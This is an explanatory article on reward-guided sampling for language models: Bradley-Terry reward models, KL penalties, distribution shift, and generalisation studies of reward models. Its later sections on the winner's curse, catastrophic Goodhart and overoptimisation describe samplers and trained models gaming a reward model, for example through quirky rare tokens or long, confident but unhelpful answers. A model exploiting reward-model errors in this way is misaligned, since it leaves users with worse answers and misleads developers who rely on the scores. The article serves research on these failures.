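# Distribution shift in reward-guided sampling: why staying close to a reward model's training data can limit what a language model produces

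## What is reward-guided sampling, and what does a reward model learn from?

Reward-guided sampling uses numerical scores to choose or steer what a language model writes. An ordinary language model, called the reference model, assigns a probability to every possible response to a prompt and generates responses according to those probabilities. A second model, the reward model, takes a prompt and a response and estimates how good the response is as a single number. A sampler then favours responses with high scores.

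The method exists because nobody can write down a formula for a good answer, but people can often tell which of two answers is better. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) based a research programme on the assumption that judging an outcome is easier than producing it for many tasks, though not for some, such as yes-or-no questions. Developers could therefore teach a model what people want, then train a second system to achieve it. The score should measure true quality, meaning correctness where a question has a right answer and considered human preference where it does not. It only estimates that quality, and the estimate is more accurate for some answers than for others.

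### From comparisons to scores

A reward model usually learns from a large set of comparisons. For each one, an annotator, human or AI, reads a prompt with two responses and picks the better one. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, notes that the model can learn from this choice even when both responses are wrong. Some annotators also record how strongly they prefer the response they picked, but developers often keep only the choice.

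To turn choices into scores, most developers use the Bradley-Terry formula, which dates from 1952. It assumes that each response has a hidden strength, and that the chance of response A beating response B depends on the gap between their scores:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(score of A − score of B)))

If A and B have equal scores, the formula gives a 50% chance that an annotator prefers A. That chance rises to about 73% if A scores one point higher, 88% for two points, and 95% for three. Conversely, if 73 of 100 annotators prefer A, the formula puts A about one point above B.

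The reward model is normally a language model with a small extra layer that converts its internal state at the end of the response into a number. Training adjusts the weights so that the formula gives high probability to the choices annotators made. The loss on one comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula gave to the annotator's choice. This loss is 0.31 when the model scores the response the annotator preferred one point above the other, and 1.31 when it scores that response one point below, where the correction to the gap is nearly three times as strong. Most of the learning therefore comes from pairs that the model ranks wrongly or scores almost equally.

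A label records which response an annotator preferred, but not why. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, gives the example of an annotator who prefers a cautious answer to a medical question over a short one that omits an important caveat. That choice doesn't show how much the annotator valued caution or brevity, or how they would rank two longer answers. The reward model has to fit one scale to many thousands of such choices, and many different scales fit them about equally well. Scales that agree on responses like those in the data can still differ on other kinds of responses.

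### Only differences within a prompt count

The Bradley-Terry formula depends only on the difference between two scores, so adding 5 to both doesn't change the prediction. The two responses in a comparison normally answer the same prompt, so the added constant can differ between prompts. Zhao proves that no such shift changes any preference probability, which means the comparisons cannot determine a zero point for the scores.

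Suppose a reward model gives scores of 2 and 1 to two answers about cooking pasta, and 7 and 6 to two answers about tax law. In each pair, it predicts a 73% chance that the first answer is preferred. The worse tax answer scores four points higher than the better pasta answer, but nothing in the training comparisons supports that difference.

*Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) used six reward models to score HelpSteer2, a public set of responses with human ratings. Differences between prompts accounted for 34% to 64% of the variation in the models' scores, but almost none of the variation in the human ratings. The free constant cannot fully explain this, because three of the six models learned from direct ratings, and training on ratings penalises a wrong offset. Thresholds also did not transfer well between datasets. For five of the six models, a threshold that kept 30% of responses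 on half of an older dataset, HelpSteer, kept 46% to 60% on HelpSteer2, though some of that rise may reflect better responses.

The raw scores carry some useful information about which prompts have good answers, though training on comparisons doesn't guarantee that they will. When Modrzejewski and Radzikowski subtracted each prompt's average score before picking the top 30% of HelpSteer responses, the selected set got worse for all six models, by 0.07 to 0.33 points on a scale from 0 to 4.

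This affects any rule of the form "accept a response that scores above 3", but not a sampler that only ranks answers to one prompt. One could also add comparisons between responses to different prompts to the training data, which would tie the separate scales together. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) points out that the theory does not require both responses to answer the same prompt.

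### Three uses of the score

The simplest way to use a reward model in sampling is best-of-N. The sampler draws N responses from the reference model, scores each one with the reward model, and returns the highest-scoring response, without changing any weights. Lambert reports that the "Pro" tiers of chat products, which spend extra computation on each query, often use related techniques. A larger N selects more strongly for high scores, but the sampler can only return responses that the reference model generates.

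A sampler can also apply scores while the response is unfinished, raising the probability of next words that seem likely to lead to a high final score. This requires estimating the final score from a partial response, which is harder than scoring a complete one.

Reinforcement learning goes further and changes the language model's weights. The model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. Developers usually start from a copy of the reference model and subtract a penalty for moving away from it, so that training maximises

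average score − β × KL divergence from the reference model

KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another. It is the logarithm of the ratio of a response's new probability to its reference probability, averaged over responses drawn from the new distribution. The result is zero when the two distributions are identical, and it grows large when the new model often writes things that the reference model would almost never write. The number β sets how heavily training penalizes this divergence. In practice, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes, the score usually arrives once, at the end of the response, while training spreads the penalty over the individual tokens (the word fragments in which a language model writes). Lambert calls this penalty the most popular restraint of its kind as of 2026, though some recent large-scale training of reasoning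 models omits it.

### The KL-regularised target

The penalised objective has an exact solution. For a given prompt, the best distribution is

new probability = reference probability × exp(score / β) / Z

where Z is whatever constant makes the probabilities add up to 1. Zhao's proof is short. At the optimum, shifting a little probability from one response to another must gain nothing. That forces the score minus β times the logarithm of (new probability / reference probability) to have the same value for every response, and rearranging gives the formula. Nobody can list all possible responses to compute Z, so reinforcement learning only approaches this target by repeated sampling. Best-of-N does not reach it exactly either, although raising N works much like lowering β.

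An invented example shows how sensitive the target is. The reference model has three possible answers to a prompt: a common one that scores 1, a less common one that scores 2, and a rare one that scores 5.

| | Usual answer (score 1) | Less usual answer (score 2) | Rare answer (score 5) | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 90% | 9.9% | 0.1% | 0 |
| β = 2 | 84.1% | 15.2% | 0.7% | 0.02 |
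| β = 1 | 73.5% | 22.0% | 4.5% | 0.20 |
| β = 0.5 | 19.5% | 15.9% | 64.6% | 3.96 |

Halving β from 1 to 0.5 raises the rare answer's share of responses from about one in twenty to nearly two in three. If its reward of 5 is accurate, the system now regularly gives an excellent answer that the reference model wrote once in a thousand tries, but if the reward is a mistake, the system is wrong most of the time.

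*GARDO* (2025), a paper on image generators, writes the same target as a ratio, in which the odds between two outputs equal their reference odds times exp(score gap / β). The formula uses only the gap between the two scores, so the arbitrary constant for each prompt cancels here as well. When the score ranks two outputs in the wrong order, the formula shifts probability towards the worse one, and the shift is larger when β is smaller.

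### Two distributions

The KL penalty measures distance from the reference model. People usually defend it as a way to keep samples where the reward model is reliable, which Zhao gives as one of the penalty's two roles. That reliability depends on the reward model's training distribution: the prompts and responses in the comparisons, and how often each kind appeared. This distribution matches the reference model's only if the reference model, or something close to it, wrote the responses that annotators compared.

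A reward model sometimes learns from text written by the language model it will later score. Lambert describes a working assumption among developers that the best comparisons come from recent versions of the model in training, because models differ in how they write. But collecting fresh comparisons is expensive, and many teams use a ready-made reward model instead. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025), a text on image generators, notes that the training loss does not require the pairs to come from the reference model, although pairs from models close to the intended one make the reward more reliable where it will be used.

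Most methods nevertheless use distance from the reference model as a proxy for distance from the reward model's training distribution. Tang, Chen and He (2026) make this substitution explicit in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*. In their theory, the responses in the reward model's training data come from the reference model, or from a mixture of models denoted by the same symbol.

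KL divergence from the reference model can understate or overstate how far samples are from the reward model's training data. If a new reference model writes long chains of reasoning but the reward model was trained only on short chat replies, every ordinary sample is unfamiliar to the reward model, even though the KL divergence is zero. If the training comparisons included many answers from a stronger model, the reward model may score such answers accurately, but the KL penalty still discourages the sampler from producing them because the reference model rarely writes them.

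Prompt shift occurs when a reward model scores responses to prompts unlike those in its training data, and response shift occurs when the responses themselves are unlike those in that data. The KL penalty addresses only response shift, and only indirectly, because it uses the reference model as a stand-in for the reward model's training data. The penalty compares two distributions over responses to the same prompt, so a system that copies the reference model exactly has zero penalty on every prompt, even one in a language absent from the training data.

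Tang and colleagues bound the combined error from shifts in prompts and responses. With scores and true quality both on a scale from 0 to 1, the gap between average score and average true quality is at most the reward model's root-mean-square error on its training distribution, times a multiplier. The multiplier comes from the chi-squared divergence, which gives more weight to large increases in rare responses than KL divergence does. It is at most the product of a prompt factor and a response factor. If coding questions made up 1% of the labelled prompts but make up half of the prompts in use, the prompt factor is about 5. A typical training error of 0.05 then allows an average error of up to 0.25 in use, even if the responses have not shifted. A response factor of 3 would raise that limit to 0.75. These are worst cases, and actual errors may be far smaller. The bound also requires that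 everything the system produces had some chance of appearing in the training data, and it depends on a training error that comparison labels do not directly reveal.

Such errors matter most when a sampler searches for high scores. Overoptimization is the point at which pursuing higher scores lowers true quality. Lambert's examples include long, confident answers that help nobody, and the repetition of rare tokens that raise the score through a quirk of the reward model's training. A KL penalty limits how far a system can go in that direction, but it doesn't correct the faulty score. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) raises this objection and calls the penalty a "last-resort hedge".

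Keeping samples close to familiar responses protects a system from high scores that are mistakes, but it also excludes responses that are unfamiliar because they are better than what the reference model usually writes. Leike and colleagues wanted machine learning to produce solutions like Move 37, a game-changing move by the Go program AlphaGo that no human would have recommended, while avoiding degenerate solutions such as exploiting a bug in a simulator. Both kinds of solution can earn a very high score, and both are improbable under a model of ordinary play, so a limit based on familiarity can exclude the good ones along with the bad.

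## How well do reward models judge unfamiliar prompts and responses?

Limits on sampling make sense only if a reward model's scores become less reliable on unfamiliar text. In an early controlled test they did, and unfamiliar responses reduced reliability more than unfamiliar prompts did. In *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*, LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023) tested one OpenAssistant reward model trained on human comparisons of English summaries. They machine-translated the prompts (the texts to summarise), the summaries, or both into French, Spanish and German, one language at a time, and counted how often the model still gave the higher score to the summary people had preferred.

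| Translated part | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 72.3% | 14.5% |
| Prompts only | 70.3% | 10.8% |
| Summaries only | 65.7% | 20.0% |
| Both | 64.4% | 19.8% |

Guessing would give 50%, so the reward model lost about 30% of its advantage over guessing when the summaries were translated, and about 9% when the prompts were. Some of this loss may come from the translation software, which could blur the difference between a good summary and a slightly worse one.

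The last column shows how far a reward model's confidence is from its accuracy. Its confidence in a comparison is the probability that the Bradley-Terry formula gives to the higher-scoring response. A well-calibrated model is right in 73% of the comparisons where its confidence is 73%. LeVine and colleagues sorted the comparisons into ten bands by confidence, measured the difference between average confidence and accuracy in each band, and averaged those differences, giving more weight to bands with more comparisons.

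They also varied how unfamiliar the text was by randomly inserting, deleting or replacing different numbers of words. As they changed more words in the summaries, accuracy at first fell faster than confidence, so overconfidence was worst for slightly unfamiliar responses. The translated summaries fell in this overconfident range, behaving like summaries with about 15% of their words changed. With heavier changes, confidence fell too, and calibration became better than on ordinary English summaries. But a model that gives every comparison a probability near 50%, and is right half the time, is perfectly calibrated and still useless for choosing between responses. It is also unclear whether the original human preferences still hold for such heavily altered text.

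Overconfidence can do harm even when the ranking is right, because the KL-regularised target shifts probability according to the size of the score gap.

### Detecting unfamiliar text from the scores

LeVine and colleagues also tried to detect unfamiliar text from the scores alone, using a formula from work on classifiers called the energy score:

energy = −log(exp(score of A) + exp(score of B))

The method treats high energy, which means low scores, as a sign of unfamiliar text. It was poor at detecting translated text. A random pair with only the summary translated had higher energy than a random English pair about 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The figure was 63% when only the prompt was translated and 77% when both were. A threshold that accepts 95% of the English pairs would also accept about 71% of the pairs with only the summary or only the prompt translated, and 60%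 of those with both translated.

This weakness can be expected because low outputs mean different things in classifiers and reward models. A classifier produces a high output for a class when the input resembles training examples of that class, so low outputs for every class suggest an unfamiliar input. A reward model's output is supposed to rise with quality, so two poor summaries have high energy even when they are familiar. Energy also depends on the arbitrary constant in each prompt's scores. Scores of 2 and 1 give an energy of −2.3, and scores of −2 and −3 give an energy of 1.7, although the predicted preference is the same.

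### Does the score depend on the request?

LeVine and colleagues suggest that translating the prompts caused only a small loss because pretraining on many languages may have let the reward model treat a French post much like an English one. But when they scrambled the prompts completely, accuracy and confidence still fell less than they expected. A summary is good only if it matches the text it summarises, so a reward model that can still pick the better summary when the source text is gibberish must be relying largely on the summary itself, perhaps on its fluency or length. Such a model loses little when the prompts change because it makes little use of them.

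Training on comparisons allows this because features of the responses alone may predict most of the labels. *RRM* (2024) gives the example of a dataset in which the preferred response is longer in 80% of pairs, so a reward model can reach 80% accuracy by counting tokens. The paper argues that ordinary training cannot always distinguish features that cause people's preferences from those that merely accompany them.

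*Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2025) directly tested how much reward models depend on the prompt by removing or replacing it. The reward models estimated the probability that a solution to a mathematics problem was correct. For each problem, a language model wrote several solutions and a reward model picked one. The reward model received the true question, no question, or a question from a different problem. The table gives the percentage of problems solved, averaged over four benchmarks.

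| Solutions and reward model | No selection | True question | No question | Wrong question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B, best of 16, Skywork 1.5B | 64.4 | 66.5 | 66.1 | 65.4 |
| Qwen 7B, best of 16, Skywork 7B | 64.4 | 67.4 | 67.2 | 64.7 |
| Llama 1B, best of 8, Llama 8B trained on outcomes | 24.8 | 35.2 | 32.2 | 24.0 |
| Llama 1B, best of 8, Llama 8B trained on steps | 24.8 | 33.0 | 31.1 | 23.2 |

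Without the question, the reward models kept 71% to 93% of the improvement from selection. Giving them the wrong question reduced the improvement more, and eliminated it with the Llama models. In a separate measurement, altering the numbers in a question changed the scores even more than replacing the whole question. So these reward models do use the question when they have it, at least to check that the solution matches it.

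Xu and colleagues conclude that reward models check a solution's consistency more than its correctness. The results fit that conclusion but don't prove it. A written solution usually repeats the problem's numbers and goal, and a human marker could also find many errors without seeing the question.

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tested general-purpose reward models on mismatched prompts by rescoring each HelpSteer2 response with each of four other prompts, chosen at random. For five reward models with about 8 billion parameters each, the true prompt gave the highest of the five scores in 88% to 99% of cases, compared with 20% expected by chance. The random prompts lowered the average score by 1.1 to 3.7 standard deviations. Prompts that were related to the original but asked for something else lowered it by 1.1 to 2.6, a smaller drop than random prompts caused for most of these models.

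These newer reward models clearly respond to the prompt, but that does not show that the prompt changes which response a sampler picks. If a wrong prompt lowers the scores of two responses equally, their order stays the same. Best-of-N mostly compares responses that are already on topic, so it matters most whether the details of the request change which one scores highest.

### Requests for a particular style

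In *RMGAP*, Zhou and Li (2026) built a benchmark to measure this. For each of 1,097 tasks, language models wrote four responses that differed clearly in formality, length, technicality, objectivity and structure. A language model then wrote four new prompts, each describing a situation that only one of the responses suited. In a task about the meaning of armed robbery, one prompt asks for a precise legal definition, which calls for a terse, formal response. Another asks for an explanation aimed at teenagers at a community safety workshop, which calls for a casual, wordy one.

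All four prompts have the same four candidate responses. A reward model that ignored the prompt would therefore rank them the same way for every prompt, pick the right response for one prompt in four, and get half of the pairwise comparisons right. The best of the 24 reward models picked the right response 49.27% of the time, about a third of the way from 25% to 100%. The best pairwise accuracy was 70%.

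Scale did not help much. The 49.27% came from Qwen3-235B, a general language model with 235 billion parameters that was asked to rank all four responses together. Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, an ordinary reward model with 8 billion parameters, reached 49.16%. It was also more consistent. When Zhou and Li reworded each prompt in two ways, the Skywork model put the four responses in the same order under all three wordings 58% of the time, compared with 16% for the Qwen model.

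Three reward models, Skywork, URM and Tulu 3, appear both here and in the mismatch test by Modrzejewski and Radzikowski. Skywork and URM each scored the true prompt above four random ones for 99% of responses, and Tulu 3 did so for 88%. When choosing among four relevant responses, the models picked the one in the style a particular person had requested 49%, 45% and 39% of the time, respectively, so they detect an answer to the wrong question far more reliably than they identify the requested style.

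RMGAP is limited evidence about unfamiliar prompts. Language models wrote all the responses and the tailored prompts, and people inspected only a fifth of the data. The requests differ only in style, and many are ordinary. Nobody established which requests fell outside each reward model's training distribution, so the benchmark measures how well scores follow a stated need, whether or not that need is rare. Scores seem unlikely to follow rarer needs any better, but RMGAP doesn't test that.

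### Responses that reward models dispute

Luo, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions*, searched for hard cases instead of writing them. They rewrote prompts from public benchmarks to make them more varied, more complex and less likely to match anyone's training data, then sampled 1,000 of them. For each prompt, they collected five responses from a pool of 20 language models. They then had ten reward models score the responses and rescaled each model's scores to run from 0 to 1.

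For each of the 45 pairs of reward models, they then found the ten largest disagreements over which of two responses was better. If one model scores response A far above response B and the other does the reverse, at least one of them is badly wrong. A language model, Claude Sonnet 4, judged which response was better in each of the 450 cases.

Agreement with the judge ranged from 91.6% for Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B to 24.9% for Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B. The latter is a newer model that does much better on RewardBench 2, a standard benchmark with fixed comparisons. The Skywork model that led the ordinary reward models on RMGAP agreed with the judge in 37.6% of its cases. The OpenAssistant model from the 2023 translation study agreed in 36.7%, a higher rate than two of the 2025 models. A good result on one test of generalisation is evidently a poor predictor of results on another.

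Every case comes from the extreme end of disagreement between reward models, so these percentages are not error rates for ordinary use. Agreement below 50% means that the judge usually disagreed with a reward model when that model differed sharply from the others. The percentage also depends on which other models were included.

Claude seems to be a fairly sound judge. Three researchers voted on 200 of the cases, and their majority agreed with Claude 94.5% of the time. Some of its verdicts are still matters of taste. In one published case, about what happens if a lemming jumps off a cliff, both responses correctly explain that lemming mass suicide is a myth, and Claude preferred the more detailed one. Based on five such cases, Luo and colleagues describe reward models that apply one standard to scientific, creative and technical tasks alike. That fits the RMGAP results, though five selected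 cases cannot show how common the problem is.

### From one set of preferences to another

Another way to test generalisation is to train a reward model on one public dataset of comparisons and test it on others. Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, did this to compare two kinds of reward model. The explicit kind is the ordinary one, with a separate score. The implicit kind comes from direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that trains a language model on comparisons without building a reward model first. DPO still defines a score:

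implicit score = β × log(new probability / reference probability)

This formula comes from solving the formula for the KL-regularised target for the score and dropping the constant for each prompt. A response scores well if training has made the language model more likely to write it, so the model's ability to judge a response is linked to its ability to produce it.

Lin and colleagues trained explicit and implicit reward models from three language models and three datasets. The two kinds did about equally well on held-out data from the training dataset, with the explicit model ahead in 52% of the experiments. On five other datasets, the explicit model was ahead in over 90% of the experiments, and the implicit model's accuracy was lower by 3 percentage points on average and by up to 7. But after training on conversations from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots, the smallest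 implicit model did about a point better than the explicit one on two of the other datasets.

They also tested the two kinds of shift separately. For prompt shift, they trained on summaries of Reddit posts and tested on summaries of news articles that the same annotators had compared. For response shift, they kept the same prompts and had a different language model write the responses. The explicit model did better in both tests. RMGAP later showed the same pattern in two Tulu 3 models, where the explicit reward model picked the right response 39% of the time and the DPO model 31%.

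The explicit models also did worse on the other datasets, where their average accuracy was 3 to 14 points below their accuracy on familiar data, depending on the language model and the training set.

*When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (Le, Cao and colleagues, 2026) helps to explain such losses. It examines weak-to-strong training, in which a larger reward model learns from comparisons labelled by a small one. This method is a stand-in for the problem of supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors. The researchers used three datasets about helpfulness and three about harmlessness, training on one at a time and testing on the other two in the same category.

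One large model was trained on HelpSteer3, a newer dataset related to HelpSteer2, using labels from a small model. It reached 75.7% on held-out HelpSteer3 comparisons but only 54.4% on Anthropic Helpful, an older set of human comparisons, where guessing would give 50%. Weak labels explain only part of this drop, because the same language model trained on the original labels reached 79.3% on HelpSteer3 and still only 61.0% on Anthropic Helpful. Training on Anthropic Helpful itself gave 72.6% there, so training on HelpSteer3 instead lowered accuracy by about 12 points.

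That was a bad case. Averaged over all the transfers, training on the original labels of the wrong dataset lowered accuracy by 5.2 points compared with training on the right one, and ordinary weak-to-strong training lowered it by a further 1.2. Le and colleagues added a penalty that keeps the reward model's internal representation of a response close to the one it had before reward training. The penalty reduced the further loss to 0.2 points but left the 5.2-point loss in place. In the bad case, it raised accuracy from 54.4% to 61.2%, about what the original labels achieved.

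The remaining loss should not all be attributed to unfamiliar text, because the datasets differ in several ways at once. Preferred responses average 389 tokens in HelpSteer3 and 56 in Anthropic Helpful, while prompts average 565 and 162 tokens. The annotators also followed different instructions, and no single scale can satisfy two groups of people who want different things. A simple preference for length probably isn't the main cause, since the preferred response is longer in 56% of HelpSteer3 pairs and 59% of Anthropic Helpful pairs. Le and colleagues say their experiments cannot separate these causes.

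### What happens to an unusual request

If someone asks for an explanation of a legal term in an unusual register, and a sampler picks the highest-scoring of several drafts, it may well reject the draft that fits the request. In RMGAP's tests, even the best reward models gave the highest score to an unsuitable style about half the time. If scores depend only weakly on the prompt, the winning draft will probably be in a generic style. This is an inference, because Zhou and Li report how often the right response won, but not which style beat it.

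Another risk is that a correct answer scores low because its approach is rare. None of these studies compared a common solution with an equally correct but unusual one, so this too is mostly inference. The closest measurement comes from the energy score. Pairs in which both the text and its summaries were in French, Spanish or German tended to have higher energy than the English originals, which means this reward model tended to score them lower, even though a French summary of a French post is a proper answer. Xu and colleagues also found that removing all the working from a solution, leaving only the final answer, changed its score more than removing the question did. They report the size of that change but not its direction, so this result doesn't show that reward models penalise correct answers with unusually little working.

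The reward model may also score one draft much higher than another with little basis. LeVine and colleagues measured this, but in only one reward model, on summaries. The disputed cases that Luo and colleagues collected suggest that newer models do it too, because a reward model that never strongly favored one draft would rarely produce the largest disagreements. But the gaps in those cases are on a rescaled range, and nobody converted them into probabilities and compared them with how often the model was right.

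## Why does choosing the highest score favour the reward model's mistakes?

A reward model can be right on average and still overrate most of the responses that a sampler uses it to pick. The highest-scoring response among many candidates usually wins partly because it is good and partly because the reward model overrated it. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, compare this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder tends to be someone who overestimated the item's value and therefore pays too much.

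### The winner's score

The effect follows from writing each score as a sum:

score = true quality + error

Suppose that quality and error are independent across the reference model's responses to a prompt, and that each follows a standard normal distribution, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Their variances add, so the scores have a variance of 2 and a standard deviation of about 1.41. The largest of 100 draws from a standard normal distribution averages about 2.5, by a formula in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* (Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues, 2024). The highest-scoring of 100 responses therefore has an expected score of 2.5 × 1.41, or about 3.5.

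Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, prove how such a score divides into its two parts. When both are normal with mean 0,

expected true quality = score × variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of error)

Here the variances are equal, so half of the winner's score is quality and half is error, about 1.8 each. A perfect judge would have chosen a response with a quality of 2.5 from the same 100.

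If the error has a standard deviation of 2, the scores have a variance of 5 and the winner's expected score rises to 5.6. A fifth of that, about 1.1, is quality, and the other 4.5 is error. On average, the less accurate reward model selects a worse response and scores it higher.

The errors in this calculation average zero over all responses, and none of the responses is unfamiliar to the reward model. Choosing the highest score is enough by itself to make the average error positive among the chosen responses.

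### From slower improvement to decline

Errors like these make the search less effective but not harmful. Expected quality is a fixed fraction of the score, so it rises with the winning score. If quality and error both have a standard deviation of 1, increasing the number of samples from 100 to 10,000 raises the winner's expected quality from 1.8 to 2.7. As long as errors are independent of quality, best-of-N cannot do worse on average than a single random draw, because extra quality can only improve a response's chance of winning.

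Large errors concentrated in a few rare responses can reverse the improvement. Suppose one response in 1,000 contains a quirk that earns it an enormous score, though such responses are only of average quality (0 on this scale). All other responses are as before, with both standard deviations equal to 1.

| N | Chance that a response with the quirk wins | True quality without the quirk | True quality with the quirk |
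|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 1.09 | 1.08 |
| 100 | 10% | 1.77 | 1.60 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 2.29 | 0.84 |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 2.72 | 0.00 |

True quality peaks at about N = 130 and then falls back to the level of an ordinary response. If responses with the quirk were gibberish, quality would fall far lower. A developer who inspected 500 random responses would have about a 60% chance of seeing none with the quirk, and the reward model's accuracy on ordinary comparisons would hardly change.

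### How far best-of-N moves from the reference model

KL divergence is the usual measure of how hard a sampler has searched, and for best-of-N it has a simple formula. Rank all possible responses by score, and let u be the fraction of the reference model's output that scores below a given response. That response wins if the other N − 1 draws all score lower, which has probability u^(N−1), and any of the N draws could be the one that produces it. Best-of-N therefore multiplies its probability by about N × u^(N−1), which is close to N for the very best responses and close to zero for poor ones. Averaging the logarithm of this factor over the winners gives

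KL divergence ≤ log N − (N − 1) / N

with natural logarithms. The limit is 3.17 for N = 64 and 5.91 for N = 1,000.

Many papers treated the formula as exact until *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that it is only an upper bound. If the reference model has only two possible answers, both equally likely, the true KL divergence never exceeds 0.69, while the formula grows without limit as n increases. For long responses the formula is usually close, because the sampler almost never draws the same text twice.

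*Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) gives similar limits for other measures. For chi-squared divergence, the limit is (N − 1)² / (2N − 1), which grows roughly in proportion to N.

| N | KL divergence, at most | Chi-squared divergence, at most | Chance that the winner is among the top 0.1% by score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.40 | 4.3 | 1% |
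| 64 | 3.17 | 31 | 6% |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 499 | 63% |
| 10,000 | 8.21 | 4,999 | over 99.9% |

From N = 64 to N = 1,000, the KL limit less than doubles, but the chance of returning a response from the top 0.1% increases tenfold. If the reward model's worst mistakes are in that group, the KL limit is a poor measure of the increased risk of returning one.

KL divergence can be far smaller than this even when the change is large. Suppose a system starts giving a harmful answer once in a thousand responses instead of once in a million, while all other responses keep their relative frequencies. The harmful answer is a thousand times more common, but the KL divergence is only 0.006. KL is small because it weights the logarithm of the thousandfold increase, about 6.9, by the answer's new share of the output, only 0.1%. The chi-squared divergence for the same change is about 1.0.

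The reward model has also had little chance to learn about such answers. For example, a training set of 100,000 comparisons between responses from the reference model contains 200,000 responses, so an answer that appears once in a million responses is probably not among them.

### Catastrophic Goodhart

In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) studied an extreme case of this weakness of KL divergence. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. They asked whether a KL penalty can guarantee good results when a reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the chance of an error larger than x shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of x. The normal distribution, by contrast, is light-tailed, and the chance of a value more than ten standard deviations above its mean is less than one in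 10²³.

When scores have heavy tails, a sampler can raise its average score with almost no KL penalty. Suppose the chance that a response scores above x is 1/x³, for any x above 1. One response in a billion then scores above 1,000. Raising the share of such responses to 1% lifts the average score by about 15, with a KL divergence of 0.15. Only one response in 10¹⁸ scores above a million, but raising the share of those to one in 100,000 also lifts the average by about 15, with a KL divergence of just 0.0003. Favouring even rarer responses can give the same gain with a divergence as close to zero as we like, because the scores grow much faster than the logarithm of their rarity.

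If the scores' tails are no heavier than a normal distribution's, a large gain in average score requires a large KL divergence. Mroueh shows that the gain is at most the standard deviation times √(2 × KL divergence). With a standard deviation of 1, a gain of 15 requires a KL divergence of at least 112.5.

Kwa and colleagues prove that when the reference model's scores are heavy-tailed, some distributions over responses combine an arbitrarily high average score with an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference model. If true quality is light-tailed, responses from such a distribution are on average almost no better than the reference model's, despite their high scores. Kwa and colleagues call this outcome catastrophic Goodhart. A larger β doesn't prevent it, because the penalty is β times the KL divergence, which can be arbitrarily small. The formula for the KL-regularised target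 also fails, because its constant Z is the average of exp(score / β) over the reference model's responses, and for heavy-tailed scores that average is infinite for every β.

The problem can also arise without a KL penalty. Kwa and colleagues also considered a system that accepts any response scoring above a threshold, assuming that the reward model's errors are independent of quality. If the errors have much heavier tails than quality does, the average quality of accepted responses returns to that of an ordinary response as the threshold rises, because a very high score almost always comes from an extreme error. If the errors have tails as thin as a normal distribution's and quality has no upper limit, average quality rises without limit.

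These results show that a bad solution with a low penalty exists, but Kwa and colleagues note that training may not find it. Real reward models also accept only texts of limited length, so their scores have a maximum and can be heavy-tailed only over a limited range. Imposing a lower maximum would rule out the infinite gains, but it wouldn't remove the quirk in the earlier example, because a faulty response there only has to rank first.

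Their measurements found little sign of heavy tails. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with two reward models, an OpenAssistant model with 1.4 billion parameters and Starling 7B-alpha. They also used Starling to score 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model. Starling's scores for random tokens were ambiguous, but the other two sets of scores looked roughly normally distributed.

They also searched directly for token sequences that Starling would overrate. The best one scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33 for the Llama model's own texts. It was so improbable that producing it 1% of the time would require a KL divergence of 13.35, as much as best-of-N with about 1.7 million samples, and would raise the average score by only about 0.02. The search covered a tiny part of the possible sequences, so a stronger one might find something worse.

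### Measuring the rise and fall

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI had measured the decline two years earlier. Measuring how true quality changes as optimisation raises the score takes a very large number of judgments, so they replaced human judges with a reward model of 6 billion parameters and treated its score as true quality. They used this model to label 100,000 comparisons, held back a tenth for testing, and trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the rest. They then used best-of-N or reinforcement learning to raise a language model's scores from the smaller models, and tracked how the large model's score changed.

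The large model's score rose and then fell as the smaller models' scores kept rising. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, two formulas fitted the results:

best-of-N: gain in true quality = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: gain in true quality = d × (α − β × log d)

The constants α and β differ between the two methods and between reward models, and this β is unrelated to the weight of the KL penalty. Gao and colleagues chose the first formula using data up to N = 1,000, then tested it up to N = 60,000 and found that it still fit.

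The best-of-N curve peaks at d = α / 2β and returns to zero at twice that distance, where the KL divergence is four times as large. If a system peaks at N = 64, the formula implies that it keeps 87% of its best gain at N = 1,000 and loses all of it only near N = 890,000. Going somewhat past the peak therefore lowers the average gain only slightly, though the average may include a few very bad responses.

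Gao and colleagues attribute α to the selection effect, which makes true quality rise more slowly than the score from the start. They think β mostly reflects responses that have moved outside the reward model's training distribution, such as answers so long that extra length no longer helps. They didn't measure these causes separately, but β shrank steadily as the reward models got larger, which would fit larger models being more reliable on unfamiliar responses.

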